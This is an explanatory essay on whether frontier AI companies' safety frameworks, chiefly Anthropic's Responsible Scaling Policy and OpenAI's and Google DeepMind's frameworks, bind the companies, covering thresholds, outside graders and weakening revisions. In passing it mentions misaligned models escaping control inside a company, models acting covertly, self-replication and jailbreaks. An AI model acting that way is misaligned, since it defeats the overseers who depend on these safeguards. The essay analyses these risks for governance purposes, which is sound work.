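# Are frontier AI safety frameworks too vague to count as real commitments?

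## What the frameworks promise and what makes a promise a commitment

A frontier AI safety framework is a document that sets out how an AI company will test its most capable models for catastrophic dangers, and what it will do if it finds them. These dangers include help with biological weapons, large cyberattacks and AI systems that escape human control. Anthropic, which makes Claude, has a Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has a Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind has a Frontier Safety Framework. Nine other companies have published similar documents.

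The companies wrote the first of these frameworks voluntarily, and largely for models that did not exist yet. Critics say the wording leaves so much to each company's judgement that the companies promise very little. The companies answer that nobody can set detailed rules for systems that have not been built. To judge between these views, a reader needs to know what a framework contains and what would make a statement in it a commitment.

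### The parts of a framework

A typical framework has four parts. The company names capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which it promises stronger protection. It describes tests meant to reveal whether a model has reached a threshold. It lists the safeguards it will then put in place, such as misuse filters, monitoring and protection against theft. Finally, it says who inside the company decides.

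*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, lists capability thresholds in nine of the twelve published frameworks and conditions for halting development in eight. By that count, the frameworks from Naver, Cohere and Nvidia have no capability thresholds.

The if-then commitment connects the parts of a framework. The company promises that if a model can do X, safeguard Y will be in place before the company goes further. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, describe the full version as using two measurements, one of the risk and one of how well the safeguards work. When the risk measurement reaches its threshold, the safeguard measurement must meet a threshold too. If it can't, the company pauses development or deployment until it can.

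For models that might help a novice make a biological weapon, a company first needs to set a threshold. According to METR, version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework set it at a model that could "significantly help" people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such weapons and use them. A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold if it gives a novice meaningful help beyond what the tools of 2021 could offer. OpenAI's threshold includes this baseline because a model that only repeats what a search engine would have found adds little danger.

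Then the company tests the model. It can ask the model written questions about pathogens and compare the answers with those of experts. It can also run an uplift trial, in which some novices attempt a task with the model and others without it, to measure how much difference the model makes.

METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), the essay that set out the general idea, works through the case of a model that is able to help with bioweapons. The developer has to make sure that no user, including its own employees, can get that help. It also has to make sure that nobody can steal the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because a thief could run the model with the restrictions stripped out. If users could still get help, the developer would have to keep the model out of use, even internally. If thieves could still get the weights, it would have to secure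 them as well as possible and build no more models with that ability until its security improved. With both protections working, it could keep selling the model, whose skill in biology would probably be useful in medicine too.

Anthropic faced a similar situation in May 2025. It activated its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards for some of its models as a precaution, although tests had not settled whether the models were dangerous. The safeguards get stricter with each level, and ASL-3 mainly added classifiers, programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers for dangerous content. Anthropic (2026) describes a "zone of ambiguity" in biology. Its models pass most of the quick tests, so the company can no longer argue that the risk is low, but passing them doesn't show that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were also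 ambiguous, and such trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the end.

So somebody has to make a judgement, and the frameworks differ on who. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the risks, but company leadership can override it. At Google DeepMind, it is unclear which body could halt a release independently of the executives, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which outside experts grade AI companies.

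### How the idea spread

METR, then called ARC Evals, consulted several parties as it developed the idea in 2023. Anthropic published the first policy on 19 September, and METR's essay came out a week later. OpenAI followed in December and Google DeepMind in May 2024.

The idea appealed partly because people who disagreed about AI could accept it. Those who wanted a moratorium would get a halt if dangerous abilities appeared, while those who thought the worry premature would see development continue if none did. METR also noted that this depended on the tests being accurate enough.

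METR expected voluntary commitments such as these policies to be "insufficient to adequately contain risks from AI". It called them a first step that companies could take themselves, and said it did not intend them to replace regulation. It edited that passage a month after publication because some readers worried that METR would seem to be offering the policies as a good substitute for regulation or for an immediate global pause. It also warned that the science of testing for catastrophic risks was very new, and that nobody could be sure of building tests that caught the early signs of danger without constantly raising false alarms.

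The other weakness METR saw was competition. Careful companies might slow down while careless ones rushed ahead, which could leave the world worse off. METR therefore included an escape clause from the beginning. A company that judged its rivals' progress unacceptably dangerous, and had tried everything else, including lobbying hard for regulation, might in some scenarios keep going. It would have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that it was invoking the clause and that its own work was no longer safe.

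At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, usually known as the Seoul commitments. Four more signed later. Each company agreed to publish a safety framework by the next summit, held in France in February 2025. The full text is available as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) in AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents. Signers also agreed to set thresholds at which a risk would be intolerable, and "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risk below them. The UK government's press release announcing the commitments, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), quotes Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, who welcomed them and added that regulation would "obviously"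 have to accompany them.

The number of companies with a framework more than doubled in 2025, to at least twelve, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) collected every retrievable public version of these documents and still found twelve publishers in September 2026. Eight of the twenty Seoul signers were not among them. METR's index, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, lists IBM with a summary of its existing practices and Samsung with a framework for AI that runs on devices. The other six, including France's Mistral and China's Zhipu, had published no framework. The Future of Life Institute found in July 2026 that DeepSeek and Alibaba's cloud division, two prominent Chinese developers that never signed, had none either.

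### Four tests

A promise can fail to bind in several ways, each of which suggests a test. A commitment is determinate if one can say in advance what would break it. It is checkable if people outside the company can find out whether the company has broken it. It is stable if the company can't just change it when it becomes hard to keep. It is enforceable if breaking it has consequences.

A promise can pass some of these four tests and fail others. The tests measure whether a commitment binds, not whether it asks for enough. A company might, for example, promise never to release a model that scores above 98 per cent on a published virology exam. That promise is determinate, and anyone with access to the model could check it. But a model that scores 97 may already be dangerous, so the promise would protect almost nobody, even if it were written into law with a heavy fine.

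xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had a real rule not far from this one. Its criterion for deploying a system was a dishonesty rate of less than one in two on a test called MASK, as Zhu documents. A model that was dishonest 49 per cent of the time would have passed. In June 2026 xAI replaced the number with a general statement about acceptable risk.

Suppose a company promises only to take "appropriate" steps to protect its models from theft. It then hires a large security team, isolates its servers and never loses a file. On any reasonable reading, it has kept its promise. But nobody could have said beforehand what would count as breaking it, and the next management could do far less under the same wording.

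A company can keep a precisely worded promise without being bound by it. Since rewriting its framework in February 2026, Anthropic has published dated safety goals that it calls "nonbinding but publicly-declared". One was to build, by January 2027, an internal method of finding weaknesses in its filters against chemical and biological weapons that did at least as well as all the outside participants in its bug bounty programme combined. Anthropic reports in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* that it met this goal on 6 October 2026. Anthropic assessed its own work, but the target was specific and published in advance, which is not true of many statements that companies call commitments.

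Withdrawal is harder to guard against. Suppose a company clearly promises to stop training if its security falls behind. Two years later, a rival is ahead and the company's next model is about to need stronger security than the company has. If the company publishes a new version of its policy without the promise and then trains the model, it hasn't broken its policy. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement about the company's first policy, described a commitment to pause as perhaps the most notable part of that policy. Anthropic loosened the commitment in its 2026 rewrite. Meta has changed the consequence of reaching its "high" risk level from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". The change is smaller than the labels suggest, because Meta still requires strong evidence that the mitigations bring the risk down to moderate. Meta also recorded the change openly.

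Many revisions are less open than that. Zhu compared successive versions of seven companies' frameworks and found 306 substantive changes to existing commitments, of which 75 per cent weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it elsewhere. The companies also added 173 new commitments. Where a company published a summary of its changes, a reader relying on it could not have identified 64 per cent of the substantive changes, including additions. That figure counts a change as missed if the company mentioned only the general type of change; on a more lenient count, it falls to 30 per cent. The exact percentages deserve some caution because Zhu used language models for both the first pass and the cross-checks, and no second person coded the changes independently.

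The Seoul commitments show that a promise can be very specific and still be unenforceable. Signers promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, and anyone can check online whether they did. Eight of the twenty have not, and the text contains no penalty.

"Too vague" is a complaint about wording. A vaguely worded promise is not determinate, and it is also harder to check, because nobody can look for a breach that nobody has defined. Precise wording is not enough to make a promise checkable, though. If a company promises to test every model once a quarter but keeps the results secret, outsiders can't know whether the tests took place unless they see the results or trust an auditor who has. Nor does precise wording by itself improve stability, which depends on the rules for amending the document, or enforceability, which depends on whether a regulator, a court or a board is able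 and willing to act.

The tests depend on one another, since a regulator can hardly punish a breach it can't identify. California law now allows fines of up to $1 million when a company violates its own framework, but Stelling and colleagues point out that what counts as a violation remains legally unclear.

Critics who complain of one of these four faults often mean all four. The Future of Life Institute faults the frameworks for "weak teeth", citing missing numerical thresholds, a lack of independent audits and unclear authority over decisions. It separately finds that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally. Better drafting could supply the thresholds and specify who decides, but it would not create independent audits, and it would not have stopped the four companies from changing their pledges.

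## Where the wording is vague and how outside graders measure it

Zach Stein-Perlman read the frameworks as they came out and found most of them vague. Until September 2025, he maintained AI Lab Watch, a website that scored AI companies on safety. In February 2025, the week of the French summit that was the Seoul signers' deadline for publishing their frameworks, he described the least a company could write and still appear to have one. The document would set vague or extremely high thresholds, leave its tests unspecified, promise to make any dangerous model safe without explaining how, and give outsiders no way to check. He thought such a document was worth little more than a promise to release AI safely, and that the new frameworks from Microsoft, Meta, xAI and Amazon were basically like that.

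Amazon, for example, promised to apply safety measures if a model reached one of its thresholds. It defined these measures only by their purpose, which was to keep users from drawing out the dangerous ability, without naming any. Meta promised to reduce the risk to "moderate levels" but, as Stelling and colleagues point out, did not define "moderate". Stein-Perlman did give Meta credit for suggesting that it would not release the weights of a dangerous model.

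The charge of vagueness fitted xAI less well, because its draft framework named particular tests and gave examples of scores that its models would have to stay below. When a commenter pointed this out, Stein-Perlman conceded that he had been mostly wrong about the thresholds. He said his main worry was that xAI's safeguards would not hold up, which is a complaint about weakness rather than wording. A model trained to refuse dangerous questions would do well on such tests, but a skilled user might still get round the refusals. According to Stelling and colleagues, xAI then removed the capability thresholds from the final version in August 2025, a month after releasing Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds on cyber tests.

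### Three kinds of vague wording

Some clauses are vague because they leave the decision to the company. In its April 2025 rewrite, OpenAI requires that safeguards against misuse "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". In AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, Stein-Perlman objects that this would be true of any model, however dangerous, since sufficient protection is by definition enough. OpenAI does list kinds of evidence it might use, such as resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its restrictions), but it doesn't say how good the results must be. Stein-Perlman also could not tell whether a model reaches OpenAI's High threshold for biology by giving meaningful help to 0.01 per cent of novices or to all of them.

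OpenAI also kept for itself the decision about when a model warrants outside testing. In the previous version, it had promised that qualified, independent third parties would audit its evaluations. Stein-Perlman says OpenAI ignored that promise, and he calls the new wording weaker but more honest. He thought the new framework was clearly better overall. In his view, OpenAI had connected its tests to its safeguards more sensibly, extended the policy to significant agents that it uses only internally, and given due attention to the danger that a misaligned model (one with aims its developers did not intend) could escape control inside the company.

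Google DeepMind gave itself more discretion in version 3.0 of its framework than in version 2.0. In version 2.0, the company wrote that a model's safety case, the structured argument that its risks are acceptable, "will be updated" as testing and threat models developed. In version 3.0, safety cases "may be updated if deemed necessary". The company also replaced the three internal councils it had named in version 2.0 with an "appropriate governance function". It aims, but does not commit, to tell the appropriate authorities if a model reaches a critical threshold and poses a material risk to public safety. xAI made a similar change in 2025, replacing a commitment to notify law enforcement immediately with "we may notify".

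A framework is also vague when the company names or implies a level but does not define it. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, Anthropic's first policy tied each level of ability to the safeguards it would require. Yet version 2.2, in force until February 2026, still had no ASL-4 standard for preventing either theft or misuse.

Anthropic now leaves the higher levels open on purpose. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company explains that it found lists of controls for future abilities "overly rigid". It keeps the ASL labels for safeguards it already has. For more dangerous models, it recommends that a developer make a "strong argument" for safety, and describes which people the argument has to cover. If AI could automate research, for instance, the developer would have to argue that even a team backed by a leading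 state would not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using or stealing the model. Anthropic admits that one developer's idea of a good risk assessment may be very different from another's. OpenAI has likewise not specified what it would do at its Critical threshold.

A company can also commit to a rule but put off defining what it requires. Anthropic originally promised to define its tests for each safety level by the time it had models at the level below. It dropped this promise in version 2.1, on 31 March 2025, arguing that dangerous abilities do not arrive in neat groups. Instead, it promised to reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards, which it can do without changing the list. The original promise had a deadline that outsiders could have checked. Anthropic activated ASL-3 in May, so under the old rule it would arguably have needed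 its ASL-4 tests by then.

In the same update, however, Anthropic added a higher threshold that covers help to state weapons programmes, and split its existing threshold for AI research into two levels. Google DeepMind says only that it is "actively researching approaches" to the most serious level of misalignment it describes.

### A threshold with two readings

A numerical threshold can still be vague. Anthropic has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, because fast enough progress could bring every other danger before anyone was ready for it. In version 3.0 of its policy, from February 2026, the test was whether AI could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers pointed out that this was unclear. It could mean either that AI systems as a whole were improving twice as fast or that researchers had become twice as productive. Anthropic chose the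 first reading in version 3.1, released that April.

The two readings differ widely. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a year, for a combined ninefold gain. Doubling the rate of progress fits two such years into one, for a gain of 9 × 9 = 81. If researchers instead became twice as productive, and this doubled the pace of algorithmic progress but added no computing power, algorithms would improve ninefold and computing power threefold, for a gain of 27. On these numbers, a company could double its researchers' productivity and still be well short of the threshold Anthropic chose.

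Anthropic said in April that the edit did not significantly change the substance of the policy. It was a little franker in its changelog, which describes the revision as mostly clarification but with "some substantive changes".

In version 3.4, in July, Anthropic resolved another ambiguity. It decided that steady or slowing progress would not meet the threshold, even if that progress was much faster than it would have been without AI's help. Anthropic also wrote that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". One way to meet it now is for models to be able to replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is for Anthropic to "observe or expect" a doubling of the rate of progress, compared with both the rate it would expect without much help from AI and the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations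 of models. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must look likely to accelerate further.

Even with all that spelled out, people who knew the policy well disagreed about whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold. METR's evaluators, who had seen a private version of Anthropic's August risk report, thought it plausible that the company's models of 15 July had already crossed it (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) reports that METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 times from Anthropic's private figures, and that most of the researchers involved, at both organisations, leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the investigation, read its published findings and concluded in *AI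 is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that Anthropic was already over the threshold.

On 10 November, Anthropic stated in a filing quoted by Zinner that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones. A day earlier, it had written that it did not consider its newest model to have met the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain. Both statements can be true, since the earlier one is about a single model and the later one is about where the company's research is heading.

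Redrafting had fixed most of what the words meant, but when the estimate is 1.97 and the threshold is 2, better wording can't settle which side of the threshold the company is on. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that much of the redacted material had "multiple plausible interpretations". Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR's evaluators found most informative. Outsiders therefore can't check for themselves whether the threshold has been met, even though it is fairly determinate, and the word "expect" lets Anthropic rely on forecasts that it does not publish.

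Other companies have handled the same danger differently. Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's framework gave a doubling of the 2020 to 2024 rate of progress as an example of what would count. Stelling and colleagues document that the company removed the number from version 3.0, which refers only to "historical rates". OpenAI still has a threshold with a figure, which is a full generation of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months.

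### What the graders score

Stelling and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI tried to measure such differences across all twelve frameworks, using 65 weighted criteria. They scored each company on each criterion from 0 per cent, if its framework did not mention the matter, to 100 per cent, if it dealt with the matter as well as possible. They graded only the frameworks themselves, so companies got no credit for excellent unpublished practices and lost no points for breaking their promises. They also calculated what a company would score if it adopted, for each criterion, the best practice in any of the twelve frameworks.

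| Area | Median | Best company | Best practices combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | OpenAI, 32% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | OpenAI, 28% | 28% |
| Treating risks | 21% | Anthropic, 41% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | Anthropic, 49% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | Anthropic, 34% | 51% |

OpenAI scored 33 per cent overall, just behind Anthropic, and Cohere came last with 8 per cent. Anthropic's score is for version 2.2 of its policy, which the company has since replaced.

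Other graders look at more than the frameworks. SaferAI's first ratings, in 2024, also counted research papers and the system cards that companies publish with new models. The Future of Life Institute and AI Lab Watch judge companies' wider conduct on safety, including their frameworks. These differences can change how companies rank. AI Lab Watch gave Google DeepMind 20 per cent and Meta 5, while Stelling and colleagues put Meta ahead, 21 to 20, because it had written more explicit commitments on how it models threats and monitors its products. In 2024, Jide Alaga and colleagues at GovAI proposed a rubric for frameworks with seven criteria and six grades from A to F. They did not apply it to any company and acknowledged that grading would take judgement.

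### Whether a low score means vague wording

Some of the 65 criteria measure vagueness. Stelling and colleagues score "we may consider" lower than "we will" and look for numbers. No company scored above 10 per cent for setting measurable targets for its misuse safeguards, such as fewer than 1 per cent of jailbreak attempts succeeding. All twelve scored below 25 per cent for defining how much risk they would accept. xAI specifies an amount of harm from misuse (more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage) and OpenAI refers to thousands of people killed or gravely injured, but neither says what probability of such harm it would tolerate.

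Other criteria have little to do with clarity. A company loses marks if it has no executive in charge of risk or no internal audit of its risk management. Cohere states plainly that it leaves out nuclear risks and AI that replicates itself, and it still comes last. Naver scores only 10 per cent overall, but it promises to test its models every three months or whenever their performance rises sixfold, a more exact commitment than most of its competitors make. Amazon has the vague safety measures that Stein-Perlman criticised, but also nearly three pages on security that name particular encryption standards. It earns the highest mark of any company for protection against theft, and 18 per cent overall.

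A high score can also mislead, because the researchers checked whether a framework contained a commitment without judging its quality. A company could score well with a precise threshold that was far too high.

The graders took their standards from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which have had decades to develop them, and they call the result an aspirational benchmark. Anthropic's score of 34 per cent measures its policy against that ideal, so it does not mean that two-thirds of the policy is vague.

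The graders are not fully independent of one another or of the companies. Siméon Campos was the lead author of the scheme that supplied the 65 criteria and a co-author of the study that applied them. SaferAI helped G42, an Emirati company, write its framework, which then came third. Stelling and colleagues disclose this and publish their reasons for all 780 scores, so readers can check for favouritism. The overall percentages are best treated as rough. The scores on single criteria, which appear beside the quoted clauses, are much better evidence about wording.

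A company could score 51 per cent, nearly triple the median, just by adopting clauses that its competitors have already published. This is directly relevant to the companies' claim that firm rules for future systems are not yet possible. The true figure is probably higher, because the published total for all the best practices on analysing and evaluating risks seems too low. It is 28 per cent, exactly what OpenAI scores alone, yet other companies beat OpenAI on several criteria in that area. On how secure a dangerous model needs to be, for example, G42 scores 90 per cent and OpenAI 10. Combining the best scores should therefore give more than 28 per cent, which would also raise the overall figure.

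Written commitments may still be hard to keep. On 24 of the 65 criteria, the top-scoring company was not among the five then leading in capabilities, and Stelling and colleagues note that such companies may face less pressure to carry out what they write. Naver, for example, has a three-month testing interval. Anthropic had the same interval but lengthened it to six months in 2024, explaining that its teams' frequent testing had come at the expense of thorough testing.

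None of the twelve companies does well on paper in the rest of the score. They do worst at looking for kinds of risk that nobody has yet listed, where no company scores above 10 per cent. OpenAI's first framework had a clause setting up a dedicated workstream to find new categories of risk, but OpenAI later removed it. Stelling and colleagues count that as a loss. Stein-Perlman was glad to see the category for unknown risks go, because he thought it had never made sense and OpenAI had ignored it.

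## Is flexibility needed, and who may change the rules?

The companies defend their loose wording by pointing out that they have to write rules now for models that do not exist yet. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, expects frameworks to change as the science of testing improves. Holden Karnofsky has made the fullest case for this flexibility. He worked with METR on the original idea for the frameworks, and in 2024 he wrote a paper on if-then commitments for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. He is not neutral, since he is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, has worked at the company full-time since January 2025, and led the 2026 rewrite of its policy.

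### What the companies could not know

When Anthropic wrote its first policy, language models were essentially chat interfaces. They now browse the web, run code and carry out long tasks on their own. At least one early rule proved unsuitable. Anthropic had planned to apply ASL-3 safeguards once a model could copy itself and survive without human help. A year later, it decided that this ability, at the level it had originally envisioned, did not require them. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), it turned the threshold into a "checkpoint" that would only prompt more testing.

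So the companies are right that rules written early can turn out to be wrong. But this rule was too cautious, and Anthropic corrected it publicly and explained why. Much of what the frameworks leave vague doesn't depend on future models. A company can already decide, for example, who has the power to halt a release.

The companies also say that tests do not give clear answers, and the evidence supports this. Karnofsky wrote in February 2026, nine months after Anthropic activated ASL-3, that the company still had no compelling evidence that the biological risk was high. The same month, Anthropic determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, but added that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgement than it would like.

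Even when tests are unclear, a company can avoid leaving the outcome to its discretion by deciding in advance what happens if doubt remains. From October 2024, Anthropic required an affirmative case that a model was "sufficiently far" from a threshold, instead of waiting for a test to show danger. Those words still call for judgement, but the rule determines what happens when nobody can make the case. Anthropic went further with Opus 4.6, publishing a report on the risk of sabotage although it thought the model was below the threshold. It had already promised such a report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5.

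### Three days late

A precise rule can also turn out to be a bad one, and then the company either follows it pointlessly or breaks it. In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and reported four kinds of lapse. It finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline. It used tasks it considered better than the placeholders listed in the policy, without amending the policy. Some tests left out basic ways of drawing out a model's full ability, such as letting it reason step by step. In one area, the tests were not designed to show that Anthropic could scale a model up sixfold before it became dangerous, a margin the policy called for.

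Anthropic judged that none of this had created more than minimal risk. It concluded that it needed better compliance tracking and "more flexibility". It doubled the testing interval and replaced the sixfold margin with informal estimates.

The margin was a bad rule because it depended on a measurement that nobody could make with confidence. By contrast, Anthropic could have met the deadline. It missed by three days because its teams were improving the tests, and a grace period of a week or two would have solved that problem. Anthropic had a lapse to report only because the rule included a number, since a three-day delay would not have broken a promise to test "regularly".

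Karnofsky's experience supports both sides. He credits the ASL-3 rules with making Anthropic's models much harder to jailbreak for help with chemical and biological weapons than they would otherwise have been. That took work from many teams with other priorities, and the policy gave them a common target. The rules for more dangerous models had a worse effect, in his view. Staff generally understood them to require protection against state-backed hackers. He saw no way to achieve that within about two years except by pausing, possibly for years, or by restricting the models so much that it would amount to a pause. As GovAI explains, this gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had reached the threshold. Karnofsky concluded that a company should set itself ambitious but achievable goals.

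The incentive to shade the evidence is a real problem. But if a company drops every rule burdensome enough to tempt it to do so, it will be left with rules that demand little of it. It could instead give the decision about the threshold to people who don't bear the burden of the rule.

Finally, the companies argue that no developer can meet the strictest standards alone. Anthropic cites a report in which the research institute RAND found that security against the most capable states is "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic also shares METR's early worry that careless rivals will pull ahead, and adds that a careful developer that fell behind could no longer do useful safety research.

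This is the strongest part of the defence for the highest levels of danger. It has little bearing on the levels that companies can already handle, and Anthropic concedes that the situation it describes "has not yet arisen". Anthropic's old policy also allowed for that situation through an escape clause, which GovAI traces to the 2023 version. There, the clause covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. From 2024, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if any rival was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection, provided Anthropic also made a serious case to the US government for regulation.

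### The argument of 2023

Critics had predicted much of this. In the autumn of 2023, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which regards smarter-than-human AI as a threat to everyone's survival, objected that the companies' conditions for stopping were vague. Siméon Campos of SaferAI called the new policies "risk management done wrong". In established practice, he argued, a company first decides what probability of a given harm it will accept, then derives its thresholds from that. Anthropic had set thresholds without stating such a probability. He proposed calling the policies "voluntary safety commitments", because "responsible scaling" implied that someone had shown the scaling to be responsible.

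The critics' larger worry was that governments would accept such policies in place of a pause in AI development. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, replied that the policies were "pauses done right" because they set conditions for stopping and for starting again. Paul Christiano, whose Alignment Research Center then housed METR, agreed that voluntary policies were not enough, but thought good ones would make effective regulation more likely. Karnofsky similarly hoped that governments might come to enforce a conditional pause because the idea appealed to so many camps.

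Governments have since enforced less than that. Several laws now require companies to publish frameworks, but Karnofsky wrote in 2026 that regulation had not come close to requiring ambitious safeguards or a pause under set conditions. Some of his critics disagreed, pointing to the European Union's code of practice, which says companies are to go ahead only if they determine that the risks are acceptable. But the code leaves that decision to the companies, which was the critics' complaint in 2023.

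Hubinger's reply also depended on Anthropic leaving its conditions in place.

### What Anthropic gave up

GovAI recounts that Anthropic used to describe its policy as a public promise not to train or deploy a model that could cause a catastrophe unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. The 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to deploy or store a model only if the model was far enough below the thresholds, or if Anthropic had the ASL-3 safeguards in place and had confirmed that the model needed nothing stronger.

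Anthropic removed the general commitment in version 3, in February 2026. It blamed a combination of three causes: the ambiguous tests made it hard to persuade anyone else that the risk was high, the political climate had turned against regulation, and a single company could not meet the highest requirements alone. In 2023, Anthropic had left ASL-4 largely undefined because it expected to understand the dangers better by the time it needed the details. As that time approached, it could have written an ASL-4 that was easy to meet, but it decided that this would "undermine the intended spirit" of the policy and gave up on defining the level.

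| | Before version 3 | Since version 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards not ready | Pause, subject to the escape clause | No general commitment to pause |
| Protection against theft by states | Anthropic's own commitment at higher thresholds | Recommendation to the whole industry |
| Model that can do an entry-level researcher's job | Affirmative case that the risks are acceptable | No longer a threshold |
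| Overall level of risk | No regular report | Risk Report every three to six months |

Anthropic kept its ASL-3 safeguards and promised to maintain them whatever its rivals do. For the rest, it relies mainly on making its safety goals public. These goals are not "hard commitments", but it says it will strive not to lower one simply because it can't meet it. By April 2026 it had met two of the goals by launching its research projects on unusually strong security and writing an internal report on how keeping data differently could improve its safeguards.

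Anthropic has to explain in its Risk Reports why it thinks the benefits of its models justify the dangers. It must admit when a model poses significant risk, even if rivals' models are just as risky. If it relies heavily on that comparison to justify going ahead, the report must be approved by its board and by the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to look after the company's public mission. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) argues through numbered claims, one of which is that severe, hidden and pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely" in its models. It then lists ways it could be wrong, including that the models might be better at acting covertly than Anthropic believes. Because the reasoning is laid out, readers can dispute it, which they could not do if the report merely stated that the safeguards are sufficient.

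Anthropic must arrange an outside review if the Trust asks for one. Otherwise, it must do so only if a model has crossed the threshold for automating AI research and it has redacted the report so heavily that readers can't judge its conclusions. Anthropic explained that no established organisations did this kind of work yet. METR nevertheless reviewed part of the August report before Anthropic had declared any model over the threshold.

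Anthropic also kept two narrow commitments to delay. The first applies if it has, or will soon have, a model over that threshold and there is "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have one. Anthropic will then wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The second applies if it has strong evidence that every competitor that has or will soon have such a model can make that argument. Anthropic will then wait until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs. Anthropic itself judges whether either condition is met.

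Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, who wrote GovAI's assessment, at first viewed the new version rather negatively but came to view it more favorably. They had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they preferred honesty about that to a promise it would not keep. They valued the Risk Reports, especially for covering some models that Anthropic uses only internally. But they feared that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises without offering anything in return. They also thought Anthropic could have committed to more with little downside, for instance by setting a minimum number of staff for its safety goals or requiring the board's approval before deploying models above a certain level.

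### Whether staff had called it binding

Some people felt misled. One critic reported that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy would stop the company from backing out of its commitments, and had invited outsiders to hold it to account. Others said that people had chosen jobs because of the promise. Karnofsky replied that he had seen few specifics about who had promised what to whom. He said he had never favoured a unilateral commitment to pause and wished the original policy had not suggested one so strongly.

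The escape clause supports him only on the point that the pledge was always conditional. But the clause was in a footnote, and GovAI found that Anthropic had given the impression of a binding commitment and failed to correct it. The clause is also no defense against the critics' other objection, that Anthropic changed the policy instead of invoking the exception, which would have meant arguing that a rival had met the conditions.

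### Loose wording and the power to rewrite

A company can have flexible rules without being free to rewrite them at will. OpenAI's April 2025 framework lets the company weaken its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed and publicly announce the adjustment, and it must still protect its models better than the rival does. The exception was public before anyone used it, and OpenAI would be breaking its own rule if it quietly lowered its safeguards to match a competitor's. Critics can still object that the exception invites a race to the bottom.

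Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard describes which thieves the company must be able to stop. It had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning very capable employees working for a foreign government. On 14 May 2025, Anthropic widened the exclusion in a footnote to cover all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. It activated ASL-3 the same month. Anthropic argued that the main biological danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which a jailbreak was more likely to cause than a theft, and that few employees would be able to steal a model anyway. That may well be right, but the company narrowed the standard shortly before having to meet it, and outsiders couldn't tell whether it would have passed under the old wording.

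Edits like this are easy to miss. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, keeps a public record of changes to AI companies' policies. In March 2025, the group noticed that Anthropic had removed several Biden-era commitments from its website. Anthropic said it still stood by them. Without such records, people outside a company would often have to compare old and new versions themselves, as Zhu did for seven frameworks.

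At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, propose changes. The board approves them "in consultation with" the Long-Term Benefit Trust, so the Trust has no veto. The Trust may also be less independent than its name suggests. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded from the company's October filing for investors that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust.

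Karnofsky rejects the charge that Anthropic can revise its policy whenever it likes. He began pushing for version 3 in February 2025, and it took a year. Smaller changes go faster, and Anthropic made four rounds of them between April and July 2026. Some made the policy stricter by giving the Trust the power to demand an outside review and veto the choice of reviewers, and by requiring Anthropic to disclose each redaction in a public Risk Report. In July, however, Anthropic stopped promising the fully unredacted reports to all regular staff with clearance, and now promises them to at least 200 employees.

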